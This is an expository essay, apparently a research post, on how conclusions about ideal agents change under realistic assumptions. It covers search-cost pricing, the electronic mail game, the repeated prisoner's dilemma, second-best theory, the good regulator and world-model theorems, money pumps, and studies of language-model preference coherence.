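Soares is right about some failures. If a program reads a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite, the prediction will be wrong whether it came from a proof or a guess. But the Löbian obstacle requires both self-reference and an agent that will not act without a proof covering everything its successor might conclude. An engineer who replaces the reservoir program after years of tests has no such proof and accepts a small risk of error. A heuristic agent could do the same, so it would not approximate the demand for certainty that causes the obstacle.

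MIRI's own work supports the first adviser, since a logical inductor can trust its future beliefs, at least in the long run. The strict form of the obstacle therefore seems to come mostly from the idealisation, particularly the requirement of proof.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof would provide certainty about the world. A proof that a gate is safe to open rests on assumptions about rainfall and the strength of the dam, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. Recent AI systems also fit the second adviser's description better than they fit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. For example, language models wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean, and a separate program checked the proofs.

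Soares has a narrower argument that does not depend on agents being theorem provers. Designers of a system that reasons about itself need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Testing gives some evidence, but less when a successor is far more capable than anything its designers have tested.

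## Economic and game-theoretic models whose conclusions reverse

Critch's bounded programs do exactly what the ideal ones do, as long as their search limit is high enough. But in some economic models, making one assumption slightly more realistic nearly reverses the conclusions about ideal buyers, sellers or players. Most of these models predict an equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own.

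### Diamond's paradox

If several shops sell the same product and buyers can compare prices freely, competition should push the price down to cost. Whenever the others charge more than cost, a shop can win all their customers by charging slightly less. In *A Model of Price Adjustment*, Diamond (1971) assumed instead that a buyer learns a shop's price only by going there, and that going to another shop takes time.

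The handbook chapter *Search* presents his argument with dollar prices, and the example here is similar. Each buyer wants one unit, which is worth $2.00 to her and costs the shop $1.00. Her first visit is free, but moving to another shop costs her 10 cents. Suppose every shop charges $1.00. A shop that raises its price to $1.10 keeps every buyer already inside, because the 10 cents they would save elsewhere only covers the cost of moving. Every other shop can do the same. Once buyers expect to pay $1.10 everywhere, a shop can charge $1.20, and then $1.30. After ten rounds the price is $2.00, the most a monopolist could charge, and any further rise would lose the sale.

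Cutting the price doesn't help a shop at any stage, because buyers elsewhere can't see the cut and those already inside would have bought anyway.

The price climbs from $1.00 to $2.00 in twenty rounds if moving on costs 5 cents, and in a hundred rounds if it costs one cent. It stays at $1.00 only if moving on costs exactly nothing, so the limit is singular.

More shops don't lower the price either. Diamond expected profits to attract new firms until each one just covered its set-up cost. With 1,000 buyers and a set-up cost of $50, there would be room for twenty shops, all charging $2.00. A single shop could serve everyone at the same price and save the $950 cost of setting up the other nineteen.

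In Diamond's own model, the price adjusts more gradually. Buyers differ in how much they dislike searching, and each has a cutoff price above which she walks out. New buyers arrive in every period, and recent prices influence their cutoffs. He proved that the price reaches the monopoly level in finite time and then stays there. He admitted that he had chosen many of his assumptions for mathematical convenience. In particular, each shop gets a fixed share of the buyers whatever it charged in the past, which he called unrealistic and important to the result. He expected that if a reputation for low prices attracted customers, the price would be somewhere between cost and the monopoly level.

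Diamond's conclusion that shops charge exactly the monopoly price fails as soon as any buyers are well informed, but prices remain close to it while such buyers are rare. Suppose ten shops share 1,000 buyers, ten of whom can see every price before they set out, and each item costs a shop $1.00. If every shop charges the monopoly price of $2.00, each sells to 100 people and earns a profit of $100. A shop that cuts its price to $1.99 attracts all ten informed buyers, sells to 109 people and earns $107.91. But shops won't cut prices far, because selling to 109 people at $1.90 would earn only $98.10, while a shop can earn $99 by charging $2.00 to its 99 uninformed customers.

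Buyers fare better in later models. Menzio and Trachter (2015) assume that some of a buyer's visits lead to one large seller and the rest to one of very many small ones. Prices then differ between sellers, and buyers keep part of the gains from trade. Their share approaches the whole as searching becomes easier, so the limit is regular again. *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions* (Adam, 2001) lets buyers see the spread of prices in each of several groups of shops, but not which shop charges what. Buyers can then choose the cheaper group, so low prices attract customers again.

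### The electronic mail game

A fact is common knowledge among some people if they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. People can't reach this state by sending messages that might get lost, because the sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived. They can reach many levels of this knowledge, but only finitely many. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players with many levels of this knowledge can behave very differently from players with common knowledge.

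Rubinstein's players have computers that exchange e-mails. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, give a version with two generals on opposite hills. An attack succeeds only if the enemy is unprepared and both generals attack. A general gets 1 for taking part in a successful attack, −M (here −3) for taking part in a failed one, and 0 for staying put. If both generals have common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, there is an equilibrium in which both attack.

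Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared, and only the northern general knows whether it is. If the enemy is unprepared, the northern general sends a messenger to tell the southern general. Each general confirms every message he receives, including confirmations, and each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost. On average, the generals send 100 messages, including the one that gets lost.

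The southern general won't attack if he hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared, which has a probability of 0.1, or the enemy is unprepared and the first messenger got lost, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. He is therefore 92% sure that the enemy is prepared.

The northern general can work this out. Suppose he has sent his message but received no confirmation. Either his message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. He therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not (50.25%) that the southern general has heard nothing and will stay put. Attacking would give him at most

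0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 3 = −1.01

so he stays put too.

Next, suppose the southern general has received the first message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing since. By the same arithmetic, there is a 50.25% chance that his confirmation got lost. In that case the northern general won't attack, so the southern general doesn't either. The same argument applies after each further message, so neither general ever attacks, even after a hundred confirmations, when both have long known that the enemy is unprepared. Even if only one messenger in a million got lost, each general would still think it just over 50% likely that his own last message was lost, and neither would attack.

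The reversal depends on the generals choosing for themselves at each point. Morris and Shin compare this with generals who always follow a rule fixed in advance. Under this rule, the northern general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the southern general attacks if he has received at least one message. Both attack with probability 0.9 × 0.99, about 89%, and the northern general attacks alone with probability 0.9%. If the generals have the same payoff, that payoff averages 0.864, compared with 0.9 if every message arrived. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination should usually be easier for processors that follow a protocol than for people with their own aims.

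The abstract of *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some arrangements with more than two players. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that the same difficulty arises in a less contrived setting, where two players receive slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs. But many people wouldn't carry the reasoning through a hundred steps, and economists have modelled players who stop after a few. Such players may be able to attack once they have exchanged more messages than they can reason about.

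### A better measure of closeness

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) relaxes the certainty required at each level of common knowledge instead of limiting the number of levels. A claim is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Common 1-belief is in effect common knowledge.

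This measure makes the limit regular in games with finitely many players and actions. If each player would do strictly worse by departing from an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs, then for some p below 1 the equilibrium survives when the payoffs are only common p-belief. In the generals' game, a general gains from attacking if he is at least M/(M + 1) sure that the other will attack, which is 75% when M is 3. Common 75%-belief that the enemy is unprepared is then enough to sustain the equilibrium in which both attack.

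The endless confirmations never produce even common 50%-belief, because whoever sent the last message thinks it was more likely lost than not. A single message with no confirmation works far better, because the generals don't come to depend on confirmations. When the message arrives, the southern general is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and the northern general is 99% sure that the southern general knows this. This is common 99%-belief, so both can attack, and the northern general's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96.

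*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes another way to avoid the problem: a mediator informs both players in the same way. Changing the payoffs can also avoid it. If a general who stays put while the other attacks loses 3 as well, attacking is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other is more than 3/7 (about 43%) likely to attack. Morris and Shin show that if the enemy is unprepared 99% of the time, this game has an equilibrium in which both generals attack at least 96% of the time, whatever system of messages they use.

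Morris and Shin use the same generals, now in peacetime, to show that the remedy also has a limit. The generals meet every weekend on a long street with an open-air bar at one end, position 0, and a restaurant at the other, position 1. If they turn up at different places, each loses the square of the distance between them. Both prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet. The local general sees the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is right 99% of the time, so the weather is always common 99%-belief.

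If it is dry, the local general's best position is

0.99 × (visitor's dry position) + 0.01 × (visitor's wet position)

and the rule for wet days is similar. The gap between his own dry and wet positions is therefore 98% of the visitor's gap. By the same reasoning the visitor's gap is 98% of his. Both can be true only if the gaps are zero, so in equilibrium the generals must meet at the same spot in all weathers. With a perfect forecast the factor would be 100%, and they could use the whole street.

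This collapse happens only if the generals care about very small gains. Suppose both go to the bar when they expect dry weather and to the restaurant when they expect wet weather. The local general's average loss is 0.0100, and he could reduce it to 0.0099 by moving a hundredth of the way along the street. If he ignores so small a gain, the sensible convention survives. It also survives if the bar and the restaurant are the only places where they can meet.

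### Doubt that restores cooperation

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a more realistic model gives a better outcome than the ideal theory does. The payoffs here are Critch's with 1 subtracted from each. In each round, the two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1.

Suppose two players, Rowena and Colin, know that they will play exactly 1,000 rounds of the prisoners' dilemma. In the last round both should defect, because nothing comes afterwards. Their choices in round 999 can't change that, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Each ends up with 0 when they could have had 1,000. People don't usually play this way. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) reviews experiments in which both players commonly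 cooperated for a while and did better than the theory predicts.

Kreps and colleagues explain this while still assuming that both players are rational and selfish. They suppose only that Colin assigns a small probability δ to Rowena being able to play nothing but the copying strategy, tit-for-tat.

If a rational Rowena ever does something that tit-for-tat would not, Colin knows what she is. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so she gets at most 2 in that round and nothing more. Colin, for his part, always has the option of cooperating until she defects. If she really is a tit-for-tat player, this earns him 1 in every remaining round, so he must expect at least δn − 1 when n rounds remain and he has just cooperated. By imitating tit-for-tat, Rowena earns nearly as much as he does. Allowing for what she may lose in particular rounds, Kreps and colleagues show that continuing to cooperate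 is worth at least

δ(n − 2) − 6

to her with these payoffs. If δ is 10%, this is more than 2 whenever more than 82 rounds remain. Until then she cooperates as long as he does.

This gives Colin a reason to cooperate, because the other player will copy any defection. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. They also prove a tighter limit for equilibria that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. When δ is 10%, no such equilibrium includes defection in the first 917 of 1,000 rounds. They add that their limits are loose.

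Even if Colin knows that Rowena isn't restricted to tit-for-tat, her doubt about whether he knows can be enough to sustain cooperation. She keeps up the pretence, and he pretends to believe it, because both profit. As with the generals, the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other's beliefs.

But only some kinds of doubt have this effect. If Colin suspects that Rowena gets more than usual from mutual cooperation, while everyone knows Colin's payoffs, the only equilibrium is still constant defection. If each suspects this of the other, long cooperation becomes possible, but so does constant defection. According to the abstract of *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also allows cooperation, along with almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure alone. A theorist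 who can choose the kind of doubt can therefore explain nearly any outcome, and only evidence about what people actually believe can narrow the choice.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well. This supports the reputation-based explanation, though people who simply like to cooperate would produce some of the same pattern.

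### The theory of the second best

Economists often describe the best state of an economy by a list of conditions, for example that no firm has market power and every polluter pays for the damage it does. Lipsey and Lancaster (1973) showed in *The General Theory of Second Best*, first published in 1956, that if one condition can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer best. A policy of meeting as many of the conditions as possible can therefore be a mistake.

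Suppose a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. If the firm sells Q units, the price is P = 10 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to people downstream, which the firm doesn't pay for. The socially best output is Q = 4, where the price equals the full cost of 6.

The monopolist earns (10 − Q − 2)Q, which is highest at Q = 4. It restricts output to keep the price up, and in this example the restriction happens to offset its disregard for the river exactly. If the government breaks it up into many competing firms, the price falls to 2 and output rises to 8. Buyers gain 24, but the monopolist loses its profit of 16 and the damage rises from 16 to 32, so total welfare falls by 8.

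Taxing the pollution while leaving the monopoly alone also does harm. A tax of 4 per unit raises the monopolist's cost to 6, which reduces output to 2 and lowers welfare by 2. Correcting both problems brings output back to 4. O'Reilly's *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* illustrates the general point with a paper mill. A competitive market always pollutes too much, but a market without competition may pollute too much or too little, and a tax equal to the damage gives the best result only under competition.

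The reversal happens because the effect of meeting one condition depends on whether the other holds. Let x and y measure how far the economy is from meeting two conditions, and suppose that welfare falls short of its maximum by

x² + y² + 2kxy

where k is a number between −1 and 1. If x is stuck at a, the best value of y is −ka. Setting y to zero, as the ideal recommends, costs k²a² in comparison. If k is zero, the two conditions don't interact and it is safe to fix one without the other. If a is small, the mistake is very small.

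Critics of the theory worried that it left governments with no usable advice, since nobody knows every fault in an economy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied that when policymakers know too little to work out the second-best policy, they should usually follow the ideal conditions anyway. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disagrees, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. He says governments should do nothing when they know too little to tell what to do.

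Governments are often between these positions. In the river example, breaking up the monopoly changes welfare by 8 − 4d, where d is the damage per unit, so a regulator only needs to know whether d is more or less than 2. Cost–benefit analysis works similarly. According to the abstract of *Second-Best Theory*, Arnold Harberger's approach brought second-best reasoning into the evaluation of public programmes, so that analysts could assess a project in the economy as it is.

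*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of the theorem from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of moral and political principles. When an ideal has several interacting requirements, someone who can't meet all of them has to check whether meeting one more is an improvement.

### Detecting a reversal in advance

A theorist can often detect a singular limit by solving the model for a small departure from the ideal and then for a much smaller one. If the limit is regular, the second answer should be closer to the ideal result. The table makes this comparison for the four models. The row for the repeated game gives only the cooperation that the theorem guarantees in the better equilibria, and actual cooperation may last longer.

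| Result | Ideal case | Small departure | A tenth of that departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, if visiting another shop has a cost | $1.00 | $2.00 (10 cents) | $2.00 (1 cent) |
| Attacks on an unprepared enemy, if confirmations can go astray | always | never (1% lost) | never (0.1% lost) |
| Opening rounds without defection, out of 1,000, if Colin has doubts | 0 | 917 (10% doubt) | 197 (1% doubt) |
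| Welfare gain from breaking up the monopolist, if it pollutes | 8 | 6.4 (damage of 0.4) | 7.84 (damage of 0.04) |

The price and the attacks don't move back at all. The gain from breaking up the monopolist does move back, so this limit is regular, and the policy is harmful only because a damage of 4 is a large departure. In the repeated game, the guarantee shrinks with the doubt, and at a doubt of 0.1% it disappears for a game of 1,000 rounds. But however small the doubt, players with enough rounds ahead of them will cooperate in most of them. It therefore matters whether the doubt is made smaller first or the game is made longer first, because the two changes push the result in opposite directions.

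All of these conclusions depend on how several choices or conditions combine, so relaxing one assumption changes more than the part of the model it describes. A shop raises its price because the others have raised theirs, and a general stays put because the other probably will. It therefore helps to ask whether anything in the model stops a small change from spreading. In Diamond's market, each round adds 10 cents to the margin over cost and nothing reduces it. Suppose instead that fear of losing customers made shops give up half of their margin in each round. The margin would then settle at 20 cents, where each round takes away 10 cents and adds 10. If visiting another shop cost one cent rather than 10, the margin would settle at 2 cents, and the competitive result would be a good approximation.

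When an outside authority controls the conditions, as in the river example, the corresponding check is to recalculate each reform's benefit with the remaining faults left in. This requires more information than the ideal theory does, but often only enough to tell which side of a threshold the economy is on.

These checks can still miss a reversal if the theorist varies the wrong assumption. When buyers can compare prices freely, the price equals cost whether there are two shops or two hundred. An economist who varied only the number of shops would have found the competitive result robust, and would not have discovered that adding a 10-cent cost of travelling to another shop could reverse it.

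## Theorems about ideal agents compared with imperfect and trained ones

The market with search costs and the generals' messages show that a conclusion about ideal agents can fail as soon as the agents are slightly less ideal. The same worry applies to two general theorems, one that a successful agent must have a model of its world, and the other that a rational agent must act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Real agents are neither fully successful nor fully rational, so we need to know what each theorem implies about an agent that only comes close.

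### The good regulator theorem

A regulator, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller, responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that regulating a system requires making a model of it. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that their paper has over 1,700 citations, and that people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

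Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome that the two produce together. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied and evenly spread. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves lower entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system.

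To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could shift probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still randomise between actions that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all except one of them without changing the entropy.

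Conant and Ashby call the rule a model because it turns each state of the system into a corresponding action. Most people expect more from a model. Suppose a sailor has to keep a cabin dry, and closing the hatch does this in rain, snow or sunshine. "Always close the hatch" is an optimal rule, and by this definition it is a model of the weather, although the sailor does the same thing whatever the weather is. A sailor who flooded the cabin every day would also achieve zero entropy, because entropy measures only how steady the outcome is. A sailor who closes the hatch with either hand at random is just as successful but has no model in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them unnecessarily complex.

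John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper on the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the principle's definition of an internal model covers even systems that don't use one, so the principle is no evidence that agents need one.

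The Good Regulator Theorem holds up well under more realistic assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to outcomes that depend partly on chance and to regulators with imperfect knowledge of the system. Like the original, the extended version shows only that a regulator never needs to act at random.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at many different goals must contain a world model, meaning an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is. A rule such as "always close the hatch" is not a world model, because it makes no predictions. The theorem limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to it directly.

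They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A goal is a series of steps, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, could either repair a machine in a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

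The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowance for regret. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The procedure for extracting the model makes the agent choose between two bets on the same event. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can flash its light and succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or sound its horn and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should begin with the signal that goes with the likelier result, which is the horn when k is small and the light when k is large. A perfect agent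 switches at k = 70, the median number of openings, and this switching point gives the probability to within about a percentage point.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because betting on a very unlikely result would break its guarantee. The table shows how large the error can be in this example.

| Guaranteed share of the best possible success rate | Values of k at which the robot may switch |
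|---|---|
| 100% | 70 |
| 50% | 68 to 72 |
| 10% | 64 to 76 |
| 1% | 59 to 80 |

Richens and colleagues also prove a general bound. If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A hundred pushes require a goal of depth 201, for which the bound is about 0.05 if the robot is perfect. The bound doubles if the robot is only guaranteed a quarter of the best success rate, and halves if the goals are four times as deep. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the bound as small as we like. So an agent that usually fails at long tasks, but still succeeds at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate, must have learned a lot about its world. The error term is explicit, like the pendulum's, and a small loss of competence changes it only slightly.

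The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound at the same depth would be 0.003, three times the probability itself, so a fairly capable agent could treat the event as impossible.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A robot that can push either of two doors and wants one open at the next moment needs to know only which is more likely to open. It makes the same choice when the chances are 90% and 80% as when they are 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind don't narrow down the value of any single transition probability.

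They tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
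| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average. Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 100 barely helped, probably because the remaining error lay in what the agents had learned. However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

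*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption of uniform competence, because real general agents are good at some tasks and poor at others. It keeps the same set-up but bounds the error separately for each transition, using only the agent's performance on goals that involve that transition. It also considers agents that do very well on short goals, rather than relying on extremely long ones. An agent can then have an accurate model of one part of its world and a useless model of another, which seems to describe existing systems better.

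A sceptic could add that an agent which handles goals about counting door openings has practically shown that it can estimate probabilities, so it is no surprise that we can read probabilities off its answers. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of such goals, and they expect many other sets would also work. But nobody has shown that the tasks people give to AI systems form a set that works.

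The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses the information. Its choices must contain enough information to simulate the world, but it might store them as an enormous list of responses, like Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions, and never plan. Richens and colleagues accept this, and they note that their proof doesn't cover agents that, like every robot, see only part of their surroundings.

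### Expected utility and money pumps

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is competent, but not that its preferences are rational. The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s does the reverse. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
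2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.

An agent that obeys all four ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

U(L) = Σ p(o) u(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is a number that represents its value to the agent. If someone is indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, we can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and then u($40) must be 0.5. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but everything else about u follows from the agent's preferences.

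The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a cent to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a dealer can trade it a plum for the apple, then a pear for the plum, then the apple for the pear. The agent then has its original apple and three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

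Completeness is harder to defend this way. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and adding a $1,000 bonus to the Paris job wouldn't settle the matter. She might swap the Paris job and its bonus for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the Paris job without the bonus, losing $1,000. But she can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Her choice then depends on her past choices as well as her current options.

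Money pumps are also a poor measure of how close an agent is to coherence. The dealer can't charge more for a swap than the agent thinks the improvement is worth, so an agent with a cycle of weak preferences loses little per round, but nothing in the argument limits the number of rounds. An agent can also lose money by choosing at random. Suppose a collector likes two paintings equally, picks between them at random whenever someone offers a swap, and ignores a one-cent fee on each swap. She will accept about 500 of 1,000 offers and lose about $5, although she has no cycle of preferences. She could stop the loss by noticing it, and so could the agent with the fruit.

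### A market with no utility function

A system may not be maximising expected utility even if nobody can pump money out of it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes trying to find the utility function of a financial market and learning that even ideal markets don't have one.

His example is a group of traders who hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them. After trading with outsiders, they hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange Apple for Google depends on which trades they made. They might be willing to swap one for one after one series of trades, but to give two Google shares for one Apple share after another.

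This happens because different trades divide the wealth differently between the traders. Suppose Ann and Bob together own 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Ann always keeps five sixths of her wealth in Apple, Bob keeps one sixth of his in Apple, and both keep the rest in Google. If they are equally rich, they want half of their combined wealth in Apple, so an Apple share must be worth the same as a Google share. If Ann has three quarters of the wealth, they want two thirds of it in Apple, so an Apple share must be worth two Google shares. The total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on those totals can give both exchange rates.

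Yet nobody can exploit this market. Ann and Bob each accept only trades that they consider improvements, so no series of trades can leave them with the same shares as before and less cash. According to Wentworth, the theorems linking inexploitability to expected utility rely on the unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on the path taken. The market's preferences are also incomplete. If one division of the shares is better for Ann and another is better for Bob, the market as a whole ranks neither above the other, like the person choosing between Paris and Rome.

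A weaker conclusion survives, that an inexploitable system never accepts a trade that is worse for one of its members and better for none. The example has its own idealisations, since real markets have trading costs and careless traders, but these don't help the original claim, which fails even in the ideal case. Wentworth thinks of an ideal agent as a limit that real agents approach, and when a real system doesn't fit the mathematics, he takes this as a sign that the mathematics needs correcting.

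### Preferences of language models

No developer builds a language model to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so any coherence in its choices comes from training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how coherent models' choices are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

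Mazeika and colleagues usually put each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a random utility model, in which the value of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μₓ, with a standard deviation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 92% of the time.

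Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that choosing at random would produce. In higher-scoring models, the fitted utilities also better predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting, and the value of a lottery was closer to the average value of its outcomes.

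This is good evidence that the answers roughly follow a ranking that becomes clearer with scale, but weaker evidence that the models are safe from money pumps. A dealer needs only one cycle that the model repeats reliably, and 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles.

The order of the options also mattered. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the fitted utilities predicted choices better when they averaged the two orders. That may be right for the overall ranking, but a model acting on a single prompt sees only one order, so when it has no clear preference, its choice depends on that order.

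### Rewording, reordering and structured inconsistency

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long software logs. Some later studies found much less stability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports on 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons. For horizons of one to five years, several model families gave the same answer less than half the time after the options swapped places. Changing the scenario moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

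*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models responded coherently to the economic content of a menu, but that their choices also changed with economically irrelevant features. It calculates choice probabilities directly from the scores that a model gives to each possible one-word answer. This method covers only immediate answers, and it is unclear whether the same preferences persist when a model deliberates.

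More detailed questions reveal failures that simple comparisons miss. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies an outcome in steps to make a ladder, then has models compare each rung with a separate statement. A model that prefers higher rungs should also rate them steadily higher against the statement. Across nine model variants with reasoning switched off, the answers followed the expected trend closely, with an average R² of 0.932 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the answers were often inconsistent between neighbouring rungs. The average score for strict monotonicity, which requires every step to go the right way, was 59.5%, while a coherent evaluator would score nearly 100%.

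*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models to judge priced offers on behalf of a person whose preferences they have read. The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, so raising both prices by $10 should never change which offer is better. No single utility function of this form fit the models' judgments. The result matters to anyone who lets a model shop for them, but the test doesn't measure the model's own preferences. The assumption is also stricter than the axioms, since a coherent buyer may care more about $10 when they have less money left.

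Random utility models treat all such failures as noise around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption and rejects it. The inconsistencies were larger or more regular than any model with a single noisy ranking would produce, and they remained when the researchers held the prompt and option order fixed.

Several rankings can produce cycles that one noisy ranking cannot. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Like Wentworth's market, this model has several sets of preferences instead of a single one. But Ann and Bob can each refuse a bad trade, while nothing in the mixture prevents the model from paying for a trade under one ranking and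 then reversing it under another.

### From answers to actions

Nothing further depends on the judgments or choices in any of these studies. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That shows agreement between two kinds of answer, but the model still doesn't have to do anything.

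*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests separately whether a model's choices are coherent and whether its preferences motivate its behaviour. It first repeats the forced-choice test on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The researchers then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and found that the preferences did not work as incentives, so coherent answers are not enough to predict what a model will work for.

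*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared ways of eliciting stated and revealed preferences and found that how large such a gap appears also depends on how researchers ask. A measured gap may therefore partly reflect the questions rather than the model.

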